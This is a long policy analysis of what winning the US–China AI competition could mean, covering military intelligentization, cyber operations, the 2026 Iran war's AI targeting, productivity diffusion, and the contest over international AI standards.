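Chinese strategists divide military modernization into mechanization (tanks, ships and aircraft), informatization (sensors and networks) and intelligentization (using AI throughout the force). China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Intelligentization and the American strategy have much in common, including faster decisions, drones and better use of intelligence.

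The best public evidence that China has acted on the idea is its military's purchases. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. They found that the Chinese military was buying AI for uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles, and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems.

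These contracts show that the Chinese military is actively pursuing intelligentization, but not that it works. They record what the military wanted to buy, and they predate ChatGPT. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so its forces have had little chance to test new methods in combat. New capabilities can also take a long time to master. In 2018, Horowitz noted that the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only beginning to become competent.

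China's political system could make its military more or less willing to rely on AI. Horowitz thinks autocrats like the idea of relying on algorithms because they do not trust their own people. But leaders who distrust their officers may refuse to let a machine, or a junior officer using one, act without approval from above.

Manufacturing capacity may matter more than AI models. Militaries have long preferred small numbers of expensive, high-quality weapons, but Horowitz expects that AI could make large numbers of cheap ones more useful again. That would favor the country that can build the most drones, which is probably China.

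American writers already treat China's plans as a reason to hurry. Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that rival states' ideas about "intelligentized warfare" pressure American forces to adopt AI faster. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that China intends to fight this way and is buying the equipment. Nobody outside its military knows how well it could do so.

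### Cyber operations

A better model helps most directly in cyber operations. An army has to build or refit tanks to use AI in them, but hackers can switch to a new model in days. In the July tests of Kimi K3, the gap between the best American and Chinese models determined whether an attack on a simulated network usually stalled or nearly succeeded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that an American lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

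How much a military gains from a lead in AI still depends heavily on its organization. Suppose a new American model finds 100 serious flaws in software that American forces use, and China gets an equally good model three months later. If the Pentagon has fixed 80 of the flaws by then, Chinese hackers can exploit only the other 20, but if it has fixed 20, they can exploit 80. Most of the value of the three-month lead therefore depends on how quickly administrators install updates.

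Attackers often lose the use of a flaw once the victim notices the attack and fixes it. A country may therefore save its best methods for a war, but by then the other side may have found and fixed the same flaws. So a short lead in AI models can bring a real advantage in cyber operations, but an attacker has to use it soon, and a defender has to use it to fix flaws in its own systems.

### The 2026 Iran war

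The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that began as a Pentagon project to analyze drone video. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams worked at once and planners had probably chosen some targets in advance.

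One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so it is still unclear how much AI contributed to the deaths.

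The war is good evidence that AI can speed up targeting, but weaker evidence of a military advantage, because the number of targets struck does not show whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Speed also multiplies mistakes. If one target record in a hundred is wrong, a staff that handles 100 targets a day makes one mistake, while a staff that handles 1,000 makes ten. To make only one, the faster staff needs records with a tenth as many errors, or better checks, even though it has less time for checking.

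People also overestimated technology in earlier wars. In the 1991 Gulf War, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. According to a government audit that Abou-Elias and Hartung cite, destroying a target took an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones. They think the volume of bombs and the weakness of the Iraqi army did more to decide the outcome than the technology did. In Vietnam, fighters on the ground used fairly simple countermeasures to defeat an expensive American sensor network.

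Success against Iran would also be weak evidence of success in a war with China over Taiwan. China could jam the drones that supply Maven with data, attack satellites and data centers, and hit the bases that American aircraft use.

### Does speed win?

Hegseth's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, turned the memorandum's slogan into a near-definition of winning: "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (quoted in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Annett likewise expects the speed and quality of decisions to be decisive.

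The argument starts from the old military idea that a side which observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent forces the opponent to respond to a situation that has already changed. AI can shorten each of these steps, so the first side to field it gains this advantage first and begins learning from its mistakes sooner. The argument also assumes that these mistakes do less harm than the delay needed to prevent them.

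The argument's early steps are plausible, and in missile defense and some cyber defense a human may be too slow. The final premise is much weaker because it depends on what the AI does. A mistake in a missile warning could start a war, whereas a bad supply forecast might leave a unit short of spare parts for a week.

Reliability is a particular problem when a technology is new. In a more recent article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes "hype periods" in which people think a system works better than it does and stop looking for errors. His best-known example of a person who kept looking is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983, Petrov's computers showed American missiles on their way, but he correctly reported a malfunction. An AI early-warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real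 ones. People may also keep distrusting a system after it has become reliable, and such excessive caution has drawbacks too.

Speed can also make a war more likely to escalate. If leaders fear they could lose a conventional war within hours, they may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch them. Better surveillance could also lead to escalation. If AI helped the United States track China's mobile missile launchers and submarines, American forces would gain an advantage in that mission. The United States could win by this criterion yet be less safe, because in a crisis Chinese leaders might feel pressure to fire their missiles before they lost them.

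Horowitz gives reasonable replies to these fears. Militaries want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, and a country confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to let a machine make decisions. These replies are fairly convincing for American nuclear weapons, but less so for China, which has a much smaller arsenal, and for conventional weapons, where the pressure to move fast is stronger. They also depend on the careful testing that Hegseth wants to speed up. Annett and Giordano warn that competition can make institutions less willing to evaluate a system thoroughly before using it.

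### The November 2026 understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. According to AsiaOne, he added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

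His first description covers any military decision, while his second covers only major actions, and he did not define "major". "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a list in seconds. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

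The understanding would not have ruled out the Minab strike if, as Amodei said, a human made the final decision. Whether a large cyberattack counts as a major military action is also unclear. Still, the understanding extends a November 2024 agreement in which President Biden and Xi said that humans should control nuclear weapons. The two governments also have a channel for AI incidents, agreed on in September and described in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Horowitz suggests going further with an agreement on autonomous weapons, modeled on a Cold War accord that reduced dangerous encounters at sea.

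Such agreements make sense even between rivals, because some Chinese gains also make Americans safer. The weight *w* on Chinese gains is usually high in military matters, but it is negative for a gain such as fewer false alarms from China's early-warning system, which adds to the American score.

### Different risks for different missions

A government that wants this kind of advantage should choose the missions that matter most and test its forces against a skilled opposing team. It might set a goal that by the end of 2028, American and allied forces can find 80 percent of the landing ships in a simulated invasion of Taiwan, with no more than one in 200 identifications wrong, while the other side jams signals and plants false data. The aim would be to convince Beijing that an invasion would fail. Reaching this goal would take drones, secure networks and trained crews as well as good models,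 and China could later regain the lead by adapting.

The acceptable risk also depends on the mission. For office work and software repairs, Hegseth's rule is mostly sound, because people can usually correct mistakes and delay is harmful. For choosing targets, a system should first perform well in realistic trials, and its users need enough time to reject its advice. For nuclear warning and launch, almost no gain in speed would justify removing human judgment.

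None of this requires developers to build more powerful models as fast as possible. Graham reported that Stanley answered calls for a slower pace by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Stanley has a point about cyber operations, where a rival that didn't slow down could soon exploit its better models. Elsewhere, a pause of a few months would set the armed forces back less than the word "disarmament" implies, because they are still learning to use the models they have.

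## Raising productivity at home

Under this criterion, a country wins if AI raises its labor productivity, or output per hour of work, more than it raises its rival's. A hospital gains if AI helps its staff get more done in a day, even if it doesn't own the best model or sell anything abroad. Labor productivity largely determines how much workers can earn, and over several decades it affects how large an army a country can afford.

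Winning by this definition depends on how much AI raises a country's output per hour above what it would have been without AI. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every figure is an estimate. Proponents seldom give a threshold or a date. A complete definition might say that by 2036 AI should add at least 5 percent to American output per hour, and no less than it adds to China's.

Selling AI abroad is different from raising productivity at home. When Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer its customers, China gains a user, but any time saved raises American productivity. Foreign sales add to the output of American AI companies, but those companies employ a tiny share of American workers. A country with no AI developers could do well by this criterion if its firms made good use of foreign models.

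### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes the main historical argument for this criterion in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), such technologies spread widely, lead to related inventions and keep improving. AI appears to do all three.

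Ding expects the largest gains from a new technology to come decades after it appears, once it has changed how most industries work. The country that spreads it most widely then gains the most, even if another country invented it. He disputes an older theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries early, while profits are high and competitors are few. In his view, how widely a technology spreads depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", the schools, training programs and professional standards that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

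His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In Britain's case, Ding puts more weight on iron machinery, which British mechanics adapted for one industry after another, than on the country's famous early cotton mills. In the decades before the First World War, Germany dominated the new synthetic dye industry, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity. Ding argues that it did so because American manufacturers used machine tools and interchangeable parts to make all sorts of goods, and American colleges trained plenty of mechanical engineers.

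Japan is the closest parallel to the present. In the 1980s it led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading power. FAI's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book, reports that Ding thinks this did not happen because American employers used computers more widely and could draw on a broad base of software engineers and computer scientists.

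Three cases can't settle the matter, and all of them have other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market, cheap resources and millions of immigrants. Japan's property and stock markets crashed around 1990, and its population was aging. Good engineering schools may be partly a result of industrial growth rather than its cause. Historians can also choose the decisive technology of an era after they know who won, which makes the theory look more accurate than it would have been as a forecast.

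AI might also spread differently from earlier technologies. Factories took decades to make full use of electric motors, partly because engineers had to redesign the factories around them. An AI system that can teach people to use it and do much of its own installation may require fewer skilled people. Still, the Japanese case is a good reason not to assume that the country with the most impressive technology companies will gain the most.

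Ding expects the United States to have the advantage because he considers it better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. He argues that China is much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggest, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. He made this judgment before AI agents came into wide use.

### A formula for the gain

A simple formula shows how a country with a weaker model can gain more from AI:

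productivity gain = share of costs AI can affect × share of firms using it × saving on those costs

Suppose AI can affect 40 percent of an economy's costs, 20 percent of firms use it, and those firms save 30 percent of the affected costs, for a gain of 2.4 percent. Another country has a weaker model that saves only 20 percent of the affected costs, but 60 percent of its firms use it, so it gains 4.8 percent. To catch up, the country with the stronger model could raise adoption to 40 percent of firms, which looks easier, or find a model that saves 60 percent.

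These are one-time gains. Once firms have adopted the tools, output per hour stays higher but does not keep growing faster. If adoption takes ten years, a gain of 4.8 percent adds just under half a percentage point to annual growth. In a paper published by the think tank EIG (2026), the economist Chad Syverson calculates that if annual productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher after a decade. In the example, 58 percent of firms would have to use the stronger model to produce a gain that large.

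The formula treats every firm as the same size and every user as equally serious. It leaves out the price of AI and the cost of retraining staff. It also assumes that AI only cuts costs, but in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), executives at American firms report that their gains come mainly from new products and higher demand.

The largest omission is AI that speeds up research. Carollo and colleagues think this has already begun, and cite the Navier–Stokes solution, research on proteins and the use of AI coding tools to develop better AI. Faster research can raise growth every year instead of once. Suppose the stronger model in the example also adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and the weaker one does not. The country with the stronger model starts with a smaller gain, 2.4 percent against 4.8 percent, but catches up in less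 than five years. After 20 years its output per hour is about 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

That calculation assumes that discoveries stay in the country that makes them, but many don't. For example, if American researchers use AI to design a better battery, Chinese factories may be the first to make it in large numbers.

### How widely firms use AI

Estimates of how many American firms use AI range from a quarter to more than half, depending on what counts as use. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the bureau's October data by firm size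 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

But more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). These data appear to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may be keener on new software than most firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that an even higher share of firms, 69 percent, used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

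Much of this use is light, and Baslandze and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years.

The formula's result depends heavily on which measure is used. If AI affects 40 percent of costs and saves 30 percent of them, the Census figure implies a gain of about 3 percent, and the four-country figure implies more than 8 percent. Both are too high as estimates of the gain so far, because most firms that use AI are not yet saving close to 30 percent of the affected costs. Carollo and colleagues report that household use is also growing rapidly, but personal uses, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, do not raise output per hour at work.

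Comparable figures for Chinese firms are much harder to find. The best-known evidence is that Chinese factories installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as American ones in 2024. Kahl and Mitre add that China is pioneering "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. However, China has several times as many factory workers, so the gap in robots installed per worker is much smaller. Many industrial robots also use little or no AI and just repeat a fixed movement.

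More adaptable robots are still rare. Chan testified that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, had announced production of more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, a tiny number for an economy of China's size. Beijing's AI Plus plan aims to put AI into industries and public services, but it doesn't show how much firms have changed.

China is probably ahead in factory automation, and the United States may well be ahead in office work, since its companies are stronger in software. The available data do not show which country gets more output from AI.

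### Productivity in late 2026

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That would be a boom if it lasted, but productivity was only 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports. Growth in the three previous quarters therefore averaged an annual rate of about 1.6 percent. Manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

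The economist Jason Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) separates this effect from the boom in data centers, which raises demand whether or not anyone becomes more productive. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Spending on data centers had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. The stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

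A country could get this whole boost without its firms getting any better at using AI. It could also lose the boost quickly if data center construction and AI share prices fell back. By the same model's estimate, growth would then be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

American productivity growth has been faster in recent years, but AI is probably not the main reason. Carollo and colleagues find that most of the improvement came before the current wave of AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears once the data are adjusted for business-cycle effects, such as firms using their existing capacity harder when demand is strong. Syverson is more open to the idea that AI is now contributing. He reasons that the longer the speedup lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is an important cause.

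Small gains so far are not strong evidence against AI's potential to raise productivity, because computers also took a long time to raise it much. American companies had been buying them for decades before the boom of 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is close to the pace in the 4.8 percent example.

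AI's contribution is even harder to isolate in China. Chinese productivity has grown faster than American for decades, mostly because it started from a much lower level and firms could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. Faster productivity growth in China is therefore not a sign that the country is winning at AI.

### Do organizations or models set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI has effects more than the models will. They expect models to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but firms still have to reorganize their work, and regulators, professions and the public have to accept the results. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April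 2025) that technologies spread more slowly than people invent them, and that the delay can be decades where mistakes are dangerous.

Medicine is one of their examples. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only about four more months. From then on, a country gains more by speeding up trials than by building a better model.

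Many AI executives expect much faster progress, a century's worth in a few years. If AI could do most research, the country with the best model might soon have better robots and cheaper energy. It might also have AI workers capable enough to join an office without anyone reorganizing it, and new companies built around them could replace old ones that were slow to change. Having the best model would then be decisive again, even if a rival had put an older model into more of its firms.

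Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Those tests covered models available in 2026, so they are weak evidence about what models will do in 2028.

The disagreement partly depends on how long it takes to test an idea. A program can run thousands of software experiments in a day, so automated research could transform software and AI development quickly. A power plant or a heart drug has to be tested in the physical world, which takes longer. Having the best model is therefore likely to become decisive in some industries long before others, and it may never be decisive in the most heavily regulated ones.

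### Is this a contest?

Both countries can become richer at once. A Chinese factory that uses AI to make cheaper batteries also lowers costs for American buyers, though it may put an American competitor out of business. So for most purposes, a measure of who is winning should give little weight to Chinese gains.

A growth advantage matters more the longer it lasts. If AI raised China's annual growth by one percentage point more than America's for 20 years, China's economy would be about 22 percent larger relative to America's than it would otherwise have been. If both countries kept spending the same share of GDP on their militaries, China's military budget would also be about 22 percent larger relative to America's. In the formula example, the country with the weaker model ends up only about 2.3 percent ahead, and a one-time gain of that size would hardly change the balance of power.

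The type of industry also matters, since Washington has more reason to worry about faster Chinese production of ships and drones than about more efficient Chinese restaurants.

### Political stability as a further criterion

Some analysts would add political stability, which Anthropic calls resilience, to the definition of winning. Kahl and Mitre warn that mass unemployment could destabilize the United States, while Beijing sees automation as an answer to its aging workforce. But China also has difficulties, including high youth unemployment.

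By early 2026, the Census Bureau's survey of firms had not shown large job losses from AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 2.3 percent of American firms thought AI had increased their employment in the previous six months, 2.0 percent thought it had reduced it, and 95.7 percent saw no change. The answers had been similar two years earlier. These figures count firms rather than jobs, so a company that cuts 10,000 jobs counts the same as a café that cuts one. But large and small firms gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the survey missed widespread layoffs at big companies.

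However, Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and think most of the transition is still ahead. In the four-country survey, executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. A 0.7 percent cut across the whole American workforce would be about a million jobs. If such cuts came, workers who had expected more jobs might well turn against AI, and their opposition could slow its adoption.

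Using stability as a criterion for winning would require a way to measure it. One possible target is for at least 80 percent of workers who lose a job to AI to find another with similar pay within a year. This is more useful than counting protests, because a government can suppress protests with censorship and police. But a government could meet the target by blocking AI, since nobody would lose a job to it. Stability therefore works better as a limit on how a country pursues its other goals than as a definition of winning.

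### Strategy and risk

A government that wants to raise productivity should focus on firms that use little or no AI, many of which are small. Kahl and Mitre propose tax credits and grants to bring AI and robotics into manufacturing, logistics and energy, along with retraining and better unemployment benefits. Ding's theory supports training large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions that hold back useful applications, for example by speeding up drug testing.

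Widespread use of AI also requires electricity. Chan testified that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American AI leaders were warning of a growing shortage of power for data centers.

Few of these measures involve China. Export controls may slow Chinese adoption by leaving firms too few chips to run their models, but they don't directly help an American machine shop. If the shop saves money by using a secure copy of a Chinese open-weight model, that counts as an American success.

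Most of the risks worth taking are in adopting AI. A government could let schools and offices try AI before the evidence is complete, and accept that many projects will fail, because people can usually drop a tool that doesn't work. It needs to be more cautious with hospitals and power grids.

If winning means raising productivity at home, there is little reason to take large risks at the frontier. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, and slower development delays those gains by six months. American output would then be about a quarter of a percent lower, or roughly $84 billion a year given the size of the economy implied by Furman's figures. That is a serious loss, but a country can recover from it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because most firms could keep improving their use of existing models during the delay.

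If automated research raised economic growth to 10 percent a year, the same six-month delay would cost nearly 5 percent of output. The country would then have a much stronger reason to stay at the frontier, but it would also be relying on far more powerful systems that their developers might not fully control.

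## Setting the standards and rules

Under this definition, a country wins if the rest of the world adopts its standards and rules for AI. Engineers and governments are deciding how AI systems should exchange data, how developers should test them and what the police may do with them. A country that uses AI well at home could still have to follow rules that other countries wrote.

### Three meanings of "standard"

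Politicians use the word "standard" for three different things:

| Meaning | Example | Who decides | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organization should manage its AI systems | Committees of engineers in bodies such as ISO, the IEC and the ITU | Standards that companies follow, and who drafted them |
| De facto standard | Nvidia's software for programming its chips | Customers | Users or sales |
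| Political norm | The European Union's ban on AI that scores people's social behavior | Governments, by law or treaty | Countries that adopt the rule and enforce it |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, publish AI standards together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments.

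When David Sacks says he wants American technology to become the global standard, he means a de facto standard, which his 80 percent test already measures. The White House claims that the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. This is nearly true by definition for de facto standards, but for formal standards or political norms it is a prediction that could be wrong. Only formal standards and political norms add something to the definition of winning that market share doesn't already cover.

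### How engineers agree on a standard

A technical standard specifies how to build a product so that it performs well enough and works with other products. Cranes in any port can lift the same shipping containers because the industry agreed on the containers' dimensions. To write a standard, a body such as ISO forms a working group of engineers, researchers and sometimes officials, who propose drafts and revise them until they reach a compromise. This takes 18 months to three years or longer, according to *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023).

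At ISO, each country has one vote on a draft. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Neither the United States nor China can pass a standard alone, but if 30 countries vote, either could block one with seven allies, since eight votes are more than a quarter of the total.

Companies can also ignore the published standard, because most international standards are voluntary. Even so, a standard can favor the country whose companies wrote it. If following the standard requires a patented invention, every company that follows it owes the patent's owner a royalty. Rivals may also have to spend money changing their products to comply, while a company whose design was adopted already complies.

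Laws and purchasing rules can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice. The European Union and China sometimes write standards into regulation, and a ministry might buy only from companies that meet a particular standard. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are also supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones when deciding which products to admit. Sheehan and Feldgoise describe how China can exploit this rule by pushing a domestic standard through the ITU, where the checks are weaker, and then requiring foreign companies in China to follow the "international" standard.

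Patents matter less for AI than for telephones. A phone has to follow the 5G standard to connect to a 5G network, but a chatbot works without meeting any ISO standard. Many published AI standards cover management tasks, such as recording risks or checking data quality, and contain little that anyone could patent. AI agents may be an exception, because they have to communicate with other companies' software. Schlenoff noted in a 2026 conference presentation that no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

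### What 5G standards did for China

Chinese companies had a large part in designing 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. By most counts, they own a third or more of the patents that companies have declared essential to it, and Huawei has declared more than any other company. Nobody checks most of these declarations. But Huawei got only part of what it wanted in 2016, when engineers chose methods of correcting transmission errors. They chose the method Huawei favored for control signals and the one favored by Qualcomm, an American chip designer, for the data itself.

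Huawei had the most declared patents, but they brought it only a modest income. It set a maximum royalty of $2.50 for each 5G phone, and earned about $560 million from all its patent licenses in 2022, less than 1 percent of its revenue. Qualcomm earned more than $6 billion from licensing that year, partly from older generations of technology.

The patents did not protect Huawei's sales either. The United States cut off much of Huawei's access to American technology from 2019, and in 2020 Britain told its phone companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Because 5G is a single worldwide standard, those companies could buy equipment from Ericsson or Nokia that did the same job, so Huawei's success in shaping the standard did not make its own equipment harder to replace.

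Washington's restrictions also led some American companies to hold back in standards bodies, because they were unsure whether they could legally share technical information with Huawei's engineers in meetings. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed its rules to let them take part.

There is some evidence that China broke the rules. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese participants in two telecom meetings had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal, but they think such cases are exceptions. When the US government asked in 2021 about Chinese influence, only one of 15 respondents from American industry described a specific case, and two more said the problem existed. Some companies may have kept quiet for fear of Beijing's reaction, so the responses do not prove that manipulation is rare, but they suggest that China did not simply take over the system.

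### Who leads the AI committees

ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. The American standards institute runs its secretariat, and its first chair worked for Huawei. In November 2026, Chinese officials said that China was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards and coordinating work on 49 more for particular industries, as 付 (2026) reports in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*. They gave no total and no American figure, so China's share is unclear. Leading a project usually means proposing it and editing the drafts, which brings influence, but other countries still have to agree.

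One of the Chinese-led standards, ISO/IEC 5259-4, covers the quality of data for AI. A Chinese official quoted by 付 says European Union bodies have adopted it as an important reference for checking whether AI systems comply with the rules. If so, this standard is better evidence of influence than the other 28 combined, because it affects what companies must do to sell in a large market.

The number of proposals is a worse measure, because the Chinese government pays companies for each one they submit to an international body, and many are poor and quickly rejected. Across all technologies, China took part in 668 ISO committees in 2021, up from 465 in 2005, but still ranked behind Britain and Germany. It ranked sixth in secretariats, with 69, while the United States ranked second.

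China has had more influence at the ITU. Brookings (2022) found that only Chinese companies had proposed facial recognition standards there. Such standards can have political effects. For instance, if a standard for police cameras included a data field for ethnicity, police could more easily sort people by ethnicity.

It is unclear how much the ITU's standards matter. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* describes them as highly influential, particularly in developing countries. But Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have stopped following them or attending ITU meetings. Both can be true, since a government with few experts may copy an ITU standard into its purchasing rules even if most of the industry ignores it. In that case, the American companies that stopped attending have left Chinese companies to write the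 standards these governments adopt.

### The American program

In its *AI Action Plan*, the White House complained that bodies such as the United Nations, the G7 and the ITU had too often favored "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The only remedy it recommended was for the State and Commerce departments to argue in these bodies for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It did not name a standard it wanted or set a target.

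CAISI, the government body that tests Chinese models, has a more specific program, an initiative on standards for AI agents that it launched in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agents' security and identity. Agents are a sensible choice because no other country has an established standard to defend.

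CAISI may not be strong enough to carry out the initiative. By November it had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Foreign governments are less likely to adopt an agency's tests if they suspect that politicians control the results.

Washington has also kept some of its rules secret. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it in September. Frontier developers may soon write some rules themselves. Under a plan Daws (2026) describes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the director of national intelligence may let them form a body to set safety and security standards.

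Part of the American goal is to have fewer rules. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes American pressure on allies to deregulate, and in November 2026 Trump again rejected global regulation. Success at this goal is hard to measure, because if other governments drop their plans for AI laws, Washington gets what it wants without adding anything to a count of adopted rules.

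### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China set out its goals in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and a July 2025 action plan, which Digital Watch lists as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The plan supports more standards work through ISO, the IEC and the ITU. At the conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international organization, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

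Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The organization was still preparing to start full operations.

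WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Serbia joined, but no European Union country did, and India and Japan also stayed out. The members have about 40 percent of the world's population, though a Chinese institute estimated nearly half. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

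The organization operates outside the United Nations system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). Still, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

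WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the UN's work. They don't include writing standards. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Chinese norms may spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents. She suspects that, for now, WAICO mostly relabels projects China was already running with individual countries.

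Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 takes WAICO more seriously. He argues that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal by training officials and bringing governments together, and that its members could then promote this approach in more influential bodies. On an ISO committee with 30 votes, for example, eight WAICO members could block a draft. But even Caster calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

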